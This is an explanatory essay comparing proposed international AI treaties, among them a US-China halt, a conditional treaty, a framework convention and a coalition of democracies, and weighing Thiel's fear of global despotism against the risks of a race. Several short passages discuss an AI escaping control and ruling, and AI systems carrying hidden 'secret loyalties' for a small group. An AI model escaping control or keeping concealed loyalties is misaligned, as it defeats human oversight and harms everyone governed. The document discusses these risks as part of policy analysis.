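Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). The coalition would secure its supply of chips, develop powerful AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the adversaries would eventually find this bargain better than competing. The plan contains no common limit on which AI systems members may train.

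The physicist Max Tegmark replied the same month that the plan was a delusion. He argued that nobody knows how to control superintelligence, so a democracy that won the race would lose control just as a dictatorship would. A defender of the coalition could answer that a comfortable lead would give democracies time to work on safety that they would not have in a close race. But they would have to use the lead to slow down, and nothing in the coalition's rules would make them do so.

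Excluded countries would also have a reason to hurry. Balakrishnan thinks China is determined not to miss this technological revolution, because it missed an earlier industrial revolution and then suffered more than a century of humiliation. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of the advanced American chips they could still buy, as they tried to build their own supply. He thought they were probably many years behind. If they catch up, the coalition will lose its main means of exclusion.

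| Design | Members | Binding rules | Who decides | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt led by the United States and China | States, eventually all of them | Limits on compute, chips outside monitored sites, and research | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China | Governments and inspectors at home; sanctions and, if needed, disruption abroad |
| Conditional treaty | States that join | Audits and safety conditions above a compute threshold | A network of AI safety institutes | The institutes, with help from their governments |
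| Framework convention | In principle every state | At first, duties to cooperate; later, limits in protocols | Meetings of the member governments | Each government at home, plus any penalties a protocol adds |
| Coalition of democracies | Democracies, then countries that accept their terms | Shared controls on chips; no limit on members' training | The coalition's governments | The same governments, through control of chips and military strength |

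In Oakeshott's terms, the halt and the coalition are both enterprise associations, so it matters whether members can leave. Coalition members could leave freely, but a country that left the halt would face pressure to return. The conditional treaty is closer to a civil association because it would only set conditions for training models safely, whether a company wanted them for medicine, films or banking.

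### One training run under four designs

Suppose a company in a rich country outside the agreement owns 10,000 H100 chips and is preparing a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This exceeds every compute limit that Scholefield and colleagues found in proposals for international agreements. At the same estimated speed per chip, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and finish in about two months.

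Sanctions work much more slowly than that, so other countries would have to act while the company was still buying chips or building its data centre, which would use about as much electricity as ten thousand American homes. They would have a fair chance of noticing. Scholefield and colleagues quote researchers who call compute "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain. For now, a few countries also control the supply of advanced chips and could withhold them. But once the company has its 10,000 chips, refusing to sell it more will not stop this run.

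Under the halt, the Council would first invite the country to join, put its chips under inspection and keep using existing models. If the government refused, it would face sanctions and, as a last step, disruption, which could mean sabotage, a cyberattack or bombing. A finished model fits on a pocket-sized drive, so bombing the data centre after training had ended might destroy the chips but leave the model intact, much as the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants left its uranium unaccounted for.

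The Council's two members might also disagree. If the company's country were a close ally of the United States, the United States might accept assurances that China did not. The Council would then be unable to act, just as the Security Council is when a permanent member uses its veto.

The institutes in the conditional treaty would have no authority over this company. The treaty's members could still sell advanced chips only to countries that had joined, a method borrowed from the ozone treaty. Joining would be more attractive than joining the halt, because the company might then pass its audits and complete the run. If the run were already under way, the institutes could do little except offer to examine the model.

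Under a framework convention, the country would probably already be a member, since joining requires little of members at first. The run would then break no rule, and other governments could only ask for information or complain at the next meeting. If the members had since added a protocol limiting compute, the country might have stayed out of it, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol.

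The coalition's response would depend on the country. It might invite a friendly democracy to join and let the run proceed. It would try to keep chips from an adversary, and if that failed, it would have a strong reason to start an even larger run of its own. Of the four designs, only this one creates a situation where the company's plans might lead other countries to undertake more runs themselves.

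### What each position could accept

Communitarians would find the framework convention easiest to accept, because governments would negotiate it and each country would decide whether to ratify it. Miller could also support the conditional treaty if each institute answered to its own parliament. Majority decisions by foreign institutes would be harder for people to accept, particularly if a pause eliminated thousands of jobs in their country. But governments would be the ones outvoted, and Miller already thinks they need mechanisms beyond the state for dangers like nuclear war.

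Recklessly risking everyone's life would surely violate Walzer's thin morality, so he might accept a common rule against it. But he would distrust a Council of two, because he wanted many centres of power. The drawback of his preference is that nobody would have a duty to stop a dangerous training run, just as nobody would have a duty to stop a massacre.

The halt would supply the strong authority Pope John XXIII argued for, but he would object if its members imposed it by force. Pope Leo XIV denies that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, which counts against Amodei's coalition and perhaps against a Council whose first two members owe their seats to their lead in AI. Zhao Tingyang would object most to the coalition, because it begins by dividing the world into insiders and adversaries.

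Among defenders of a society of states, Bull would see the Council as a case of great powers managing common affairs. Nardin would ask whether the rules also bound those powers. He could accept the conditional treaty if American and Chinese companies had to pass the same audits as everyone else, and if states granted the institutes' powers by law. Rawls would find a coalition of democracies too narrow, because he admitted "decent" peoples without elections. He would also object to using military superiority to make them democratic.

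Habermas would struggle to place AI on one of his three levels. A compute limit may prevent a catastrophe, which would make it a matter for the world organisation. But it also determines which companies can compete, which would make it a matter for the regional negotiators. He would probably want parliaments to control the limit and experts to do the testing. Held would want a vote for everyone the risk affects, which for superintelligence means everyone on earth. Pogge accepted a central authority to eliminate weapons of mass destruction, so he could support the halt if he thought superintelligence was as dangerous.

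Supporters of a world state would choose the halt but consider it unfinished. It could be enforced against a small country, but if either the United States or China decided to resume training, only the other could try to stop it. Gentz's objection to Kant's league applies here because the agreement would last only as long as both countries wanted it to. A limited world government of the kind Clark and Sohn designed could in principle overrule them, but only after they gave up the armed forces that would let them resist.

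The conditional treaty would suit more of these positions than any other design, mainly because it applies the same rule to strong and weak members and leaves outsiders alone. But leaving outsiders alone is also its greatest weakness if a single training run could cause a worldwide disaster. People who think such a disaster is likely have a serious reason to prefer the halt, while those who think it very unlikely will see the halt as two powerful countries threatening the rest over a forecast.

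### The right to set the limit

The UN panel only advises, so it passes Buchanan and Keohane's test of legitimacy fairly easily, as the World Health Organization does. A body that can close a data centre needs a stronger claim to authority.

The halt would have difficulty meeting several of their conditions. Its comparative benefit would be enormous if it prevented human extinction, but people who doubt that danger would see mainly the lost medicines and income. Nobody can yet measure the chance that a given model will escape control, whereas scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer. Outsiders would also have to trust intelligence agencies for much of the evidence about hidden chips.

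Restrictions on research could make this worse. Critics would find it hard to challenge the limit, because some studies that might show whether it was too strict or too loose could be illegal. Scher and colleagues intend the restrictions to be narrow. The Council could also license independent scientists to do these studies under supervision and publish their findings, except for details that would help someone build a dangerous model.

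Consent would be doubtful too. Only one of the Council's first two members is a democracy, and others would join knowing they would face sanctions if they refused. The coalition of democracies does better on this condition, because all its governments answer to voters. But most of the people who would bear the risks of its race could not vote in any of its member countries, and they count for little under Buchanan and Keohane's test.

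Balakrishnan's standard is more demanding on this point. He wants every state to have a meaningful stake in the rules, including those without "the most advanced models, the deepest pockets" or large armies. A framework convention could meet this standard from the start, although it would bring few benefits until governments added limits. The conditional treaty could meet it if every member had a say in setting the threshold. Its institutes would also need to have access to the models they were testing without relying on the companies' goodwill.

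The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal object to judging AI governance mainly by its results. In "Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance" (2022), they argued that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum in how decisions are made, and concluded that much of existing global AI governance falls short. By their standard, making good decisions about which companies to stop would not be enough to give an expert network the authority to stop them.

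Their argument does not require an election for every technical post. Elected governments could decide how much risk is acceptable and who has to prove safety, and the institutes could then test particular models against those rules. It is harder to say who should set the compute threshold. Engineers have to advise on it, and it may need to change several times a year, but whoever raises it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP also decides how much risk everyone else must accept. Governments could set a range in the treaty and let experts move the threshold within it, subject to a vote if enough members objected.

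## Could an AI treaty lead to global despotism?

A compute threshold that experts changed several times a year would need inspectors to check compliance and someone to act on violations. Critics of AI treaties fear that these powers would grow until a body founded to prevent one disaster ruled the world, and that AI would then make its rule permanent. Many treaty supporters fear a similar outcome, but they expect it to come from the race to superintelligence, whose winner might be able to rule everyone else.

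### Peter Thiel's argument

The best-known critic is Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Since 2025 he has lectured on the Antichrist, the false saviour who, in Christian prophecy, rules the world shortly before it ends. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, Thiel told a private audience that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". The Antichrist would win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising peace and safety. Thiel called the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg the Antichrist's "legionnaires", because he thinks they want a world government to stop science. That is unfair to Yudkowsky, who wants to ban work towards superintelligence but not science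 in general.

Thiel made the same point in a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, saying that one-world governance is people's default answer to every danger to humanity's survival. For AI, he thought, this would mean a government that controlled all the computers and logged every keystroke. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China* quotes him saying on Joe Rogan's podcast that global governance of compute sounded even worse to him than the dangers it was supposed to prevent.

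Thiel has also written two essays with Sam Wolfe for the religious magazine First Things. *Voyages to the End of the World*, from October 2025, traces the idea of a scientific world empire through four works of fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, a billionaire stages a fake alien invasion that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. Thiel and Wolfe see the same logic in the atomic scientists' slogan "One world or none", and note that fears of AI, climate change and bioweapons have multiplied since the Cold War. They refuse to choose between world government and destruction, and hope instead for new technologies and "strange new possibilities". But unlike the invasion in *Watchmen*, the atomic bomb was a real danger. If AI is too, Thiel and Wolfe's hope does not provide a way to avoid it.

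Thiel and Wolfe's July 2026 essay, *The Pope and the Antichrist*, argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed the end times had come. Its portrait of the Antichrist as a kindly scholar who offers universal peace comes from the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. The essay mentions AI only once, in a list of things young people fear, and makes no argument about treaties. It also does not mention that Benedict himself called for a world political authority able to make every party comply.

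In Nashville in the autumn of 2026, Thiel described regulating AI as a step towards centralised control. Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting the technology's unpopularity.

### The argument without the theology

People who do not believe in the Antichrist can still take the underlying argument seriously. *EA as Antichrist*, a post written for supporters of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible), offers a secular version. With a point from one of Thiel's talks added, it goes roughly like this:

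1. Rulers often gain total power by promising to protect people from something worse.
2. A threat to the whole world seems to call for power over the whole world.
3. Frightened people do not look closely at the terms they are accepting.
4. A world authority that held back technology would also hold back growth, and people would fight over what was left.
5. The authority would become harsher in order to control them.

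The third step comes from Thiel's worry, quoted in the magazine Arc, that fear of a world war will push people into an unjust peace.

Emergency powers can become permanent. In February 1933, the day after a fire in the German parliament, Hitler's government persuaded President Hindenburg to suspend civil liberties, and they were not restored while the Nazis ruled. But Britain also censored letters and detained people without trial during the Second World War, and it gave up most of these powers soon afterward. British ministers had to answer to Parliament throughout the war, and in July 1945 voters removed Winston Churchill, the wartime prime minister. The danger is therefore a reason to ask who could take emergency powers away again, but not to refuse them in every case.

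Thiel's case also depends on how powerful AI will be. He has said that AI is more than a "nothing burger" but less than a total transformation of society, and has compared it to the internet of the late 1990s. If he is right, a worldwide limit on computing would be a huge intrusion for a small gain, but AI of that kind probably could not make a tyranny permanent. Someone who fears permanent AI-powered despotism must think that AI could become extremely powerful, and so cannot easily dismiss the dangers that lead people to propose a treaty. When an audience member suggested to Thiel that AI might matter more than anything else, he conceded that such a future would be "uncomfortably centralizing".

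Thiel also argued, at the Aspen Ideas Festival in June 2026, that Pope Leo's appeal for regulation would slow only the American side of the AI race, making the pope in effect an agent of the Chinese Communists. The audience laughed, according to the National Catholic Reporter. The worry is reasonable if the rules bind only one country. A treaty binding both the United States and China would address it, but that is the global regulation Thiel fears most.

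Thiel also has money at stake. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, notes that he backed dozens of AI companies early, and that his Antichrist looks remarkably like the people who want to regulate him. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but it does not refute them. Other people with a great deal to lose have taken the opposite side. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on the industry to slow down deliberately, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. However, the heads of leading companies might also gain from rules that kept new rivals out.

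### What the American government objects to

The Trump administration's objections overlap with Thiel's. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He argued that heavy regulation encourages centralisation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. He rejected global governance of AI again at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

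By November Trump had accepted minimal guardrails on AI in principle, though two months earlier he had said that controlling it required only a smart president, according to the *New York Times*.

Kratsios objected to international bodies that could give the United States orders. The proposed halt's two-member Council could not do that, because America would have a veto. Americans might still dislike having Chinese inspectors in their data centres. A president who could decide alone what AI companies may do would have a good deal of centralised control, although voters and courts could restrain him.

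### From a limit on computing to permanent rule

Nobody can tell from outside a building what its chips are calculating, so to enforce a limit, governments would have to know who owns the chips and check how the owners use them. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty proposes the halt, want mandatory reporting and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites.

Inspectors who began with data centres would probably have to widen their search, perhaps to offices and spare rooms, as training came to need fewer chips. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after 32 months a single H100 chip could train a model that had once needed 16 of them, in the same two years. The chips needed would then cost about as much as a car instead of a house.

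The draft treaty's limits on research could slow this trend, but enforcing them would require monitoring researchers as well as machines, and Scher and colleagues say the restrictions may eventually expand. Over decades, a Council could hardly avoid either searching for ever smaller collections of chips or supervising more and more kinds of research.

Inspectors also see things that have nothing to do with their task. During the UN's inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence services hid equipment in the inspectors' operation and used it to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military, the *Washington Post* reported in 1999. Inspectors under an AI treaty would enter data centres, which hold the records of hospitals, newspapers and opposition parties. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant controls on chips will reduce the need for inspections. That would keep inspectors out of those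 buildings, but whoever operated controls that could stop forbidden training might also be able to stop other work, such as a newspaper's.

Something like this has happened with payments. Banks founded the messaging network SWIFT in 1973 to send one another payment instructions. In 2012, under EU sanctions, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, which made it very hard for Iran to trade. Thiel exaggerates when he counts financial surveillance and sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like system" that already exists, but governments did turn SWIFT, a technical service, into a means of coercion.

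Emergencies could widen the Council's powers further. The Council would want authority to stop a training run before its members had finished debating. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, only a few governments would have to approve changes to the agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. Emergency powers can outlast their original purpose. In 2001 the US Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, and later presidents used the same law against al-Shabaab, a Somali group that did not exist when the law passed.

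Inspection agencies do not always gain power in this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency has inspected nuclear sites for more than sixty years without acquiring a police force, and governments still refuse it entry. But the comparison is imperfect, because AI may become part of nearly every business, which uranium never did.

### Why a despotism might not end

Bostrom largely shaped the modern fear of permanent rule. In 2002 he listed a repressive world regime among the risks that could permanently ruin humanity's future. In 2006 he used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI system or a set of self-enforcing rules, so a sufficiently strong treaty might count as one. Bostrom thought a singleton could end arms races, but that if it went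 wrong, there would be nobody outside it to correct it.

Thiel has grounds to connect Bostrom with surveillance. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if some invention made it easy for anyone to destroy a city. He imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that software would monitor for signs of a crime. The name was ironic, and he discussed the danger of totalitarianism at length. But he concluded that civilisation might need both very effective policing and stronger global governance to survive such an invention.

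In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan gave two main reasons why totalitarian states had not lasted. Leaders die, and the successors of Stalin and Mao relaxed their rule. Totalitarian elites could also see that people in freer countries were richer, and some of them lost faith in their own system. New technology could keep a leader alive or make successors more loyal, and a world government would leave no freer countries for elites to see.

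Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He raised this to 25 per cent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 per cent if the number did not fall. These are guesses, but they suggest that a treaty is much less dangerous than a world state, because countries that sign a treaty continue to exist.

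Caplan wrote before modern AI, which could remove both weaknesses more thoroughly. In 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems as capable as people could preserve a precise record of a ruler's aims and pursue them for millions of years. Copies of these systems could check one another for changes, so the regime would not depend on an heir's loyalty.

Such systems could also do the work that now requires people's cooperation. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and well over 150,000 informers to watch 16 million people. AI can already read and summarise far more messages than any such force could. In August 1991 Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a leader with AI soldiers and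 officials would not need to worry about such refusals. A few people might also build secret loyalties into systems that everyone else trusted.

The risk of despotism therefore differs greatly between treaty designs. Unless someone cheated, the halt would stop everyone, including its own enforcers, from training AI that could replace a despot's soldiers and successors. Existing models could still be used for surveillance, however. The proposed international laboratory would be more dangerous because it would put the world's most powerful AI under one management.

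### The opposite fear

A world ruler could also emerge because governments failed to agree on a treaty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in the race between the United States and China. The country that starts a race may be overtaken, the race may cause a war, and whoever reaches superintelligence first may lose control of it.

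AI may speed up its own improvement, which could quickly give one country a decisive lead. Some analysts think that country could then use superintelligence to find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missiles, or to build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival could no longer threaten to strike back, and the leading country could turn a world of separate states into a hierarchy with itself at the top.

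The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because he expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others think spies would quickly erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that even a mistaken fear of losing the ability to retaliate could make a government quick to strike in a crisis. Each side may also misjudge who is ahead, because governments cannot count AI capabilities the way they count missiles.

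If the winner could not control its system, the AI itself might end up ruling. A company that reached superintelligence first might also be able to seize power, perhaps with help from people in government. Rendall and colleagues do not think a race to superintelligence is inevitable, since China does not yet seem intent on one. They advise the United States to avoid provoking it and to improve safety both on its own and with other countries.

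### A bargain before anyone knows the winner

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue for dealing with this problem early. They write that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade and leave one group with overwhelming power. Nobody yet knows which group that would be, so rivals may still be able to agree to share power whatever happens. Once one side was clearly winning, it would have much less reason to sign.

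Both sides could gain from such a bargain. Without it, two governments with equal chances would each be as likely to live at the other's mercy as to rule the world. A guaranteed half of the wealth superintelligence could produce would make either country far richer than it is today, and the second half would probably improve its people's lives much less than the first.

But the winner could break its promise once nobody was strong enough to object. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments. Each side could, for example, inspect how the other trained its systems and check that those systems would refuse to help anyone break the deal, but nobody yet knows how to check this reliably. Governments also have little reason to bargain unless they believe they might lose, and Trump has insisted that the United States is leading China "and all others"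 and will continue to do so.

A power-sharing deal would need less surveillance than a halt, at least at first, because it would not forbid anyone from training a model. For the same reason, it would do little to reduce the danger that both sides lose control.

### Which risk is larger?

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but judge this risk smaller than the one on the present course. They also accept that the United States would lose its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. They think the treaty is worth these drawbacks because superintelligence could kill everyone, and they consider even a 10 per cent chance of that unacceptable. An AI race carries authoritarian risks too, since governments could use the resulting AI for mass surveillance and police repression.

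The argument for a halt is good if superintelligence is within reach. A halt would leave nearly two hundred states with their own territories and armies, and the two most powerful would be rivals with a reason to watch each other. It could lead to despotism only if those two cooperated to oppress everyone else or one defeated the other. The race to build superintelligence could produce a single ruler without any cooperation. But if progress is about to level off, as Thiel half expects, the race is much less dangerous, and decades of monitoring would be harder to justify.

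The comparison also depends on whether the treaty would last. Suppose the race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in permanent rule by the winner or by an AI. Suppose also a treaty has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a despotism and, if it does not, a 20 per cent chance of collapsing and restarting the race. The total risk under the treaty is then about 4 per cent. A safeguard that cut the chance of despotism to 1 per cent but raised the chance of collapse to 40 per cent would increase the total to about 5 per cent.

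If the race carried only a 2 per cent risk, the result would reverse. The treaty without the safeguard would be slightly more dangerous than the race, at about 2.4 per cent, and the safeguard would reduce the risk to about 1.8 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why two people who fear tyranny equally can disagree about how tightly to restrain a treaty body.

### Safeguards and what they cost

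The simplest protection is a narrow mandate. The treaty could give its Council power over very large training runs and big collections of chips, and none over what people do with finished models. Members could still widen the mandate, but they would have to do it openly. Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons did this in 2018, when they voted 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to let it say who was responsible for chemical attacks. Until then it could investigate attacks but generally not assign blame. But companies would look for methods a narrow mandate did not cover, such as spreading one training run over many small sites. If every parliament had to approve a wider mandate, the run could be over before the Council was allowed to investigate it.

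An expiry date would force members to decide again whether they still wanted the treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The wider membership should decide on renewal, because a Council that could renew its own powers would probably keep doing so. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, but presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. As the expiry date approached, however, each country would have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare designs in case the others voted against renewal. Staggered dates would reduce this problem, since the emergency powers could expire every year or two while the basic limit on training continued.

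The right to leave is members' best protection against a Council that abuses its power, but it also does the most damage to enforcement. A country with a large data centre could leave and immediately begin a forbidden training run. The treaty could require a departing country to give long notice, let inspectors stay during that period, and return chips it had bought as a member. American nuclear trade agreements include a similar right to demand material back. Each condition would make a departure safer for other countries but make it harder for a small country to escape unjust treatment. A fairly generous right to leave would be workable under a conditional treaty but not under the halt, which depends on every country obeying.

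Members could also divide control of inspections so that no single government ran them. Brazil and Argentina have done this since 1991 through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites, alongside international inspectors. In the proposed halt, the United States and China would each do their own checking. Other countries would be safer if some inspectors came from states allied with neither.

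The same idea could apply to locks on chips, which might respond only if three of five separate keyholders agreed. If chips ran until the keyholders locked them, a disagreement would allow a dangerous training run to continue, but if chips needed their regular approval to keep running, a disagreement could shut down hospitals and banks. A sensible compromise might require regular approval only for the largest training clusters and leave alone chips that merely run existing models.

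Courts could protect people whom the Council accused wrongly. In October 2001 the UN Security Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and governments froze his assets. He could not see the evidence or contest it before a judge. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European measure against him because it violated his rights, and the Security Council later appointed an independent official to review such cases. The committee removed him from its list in 2012.

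A judge who took that long would be no help to an AI company. But if judges had to hear both sides before a shutdown, a forbidden training run might finish first. The Council could close a data centre at once, provided that a court reviewed the evidence within weeks and awarded compensation for mistakes. Intelligence agencies would have to show the judges their evidence, but they might refuse if it revealed their sources.

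Kadi won because European governments generally obey the EU's court. The court overseeing the halt would also have to rule against the United States and China, and neither has a good record of obeying international judges when important interests are at stake. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by mining Nicaragua's harbours and arming rebels there. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and that October it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.
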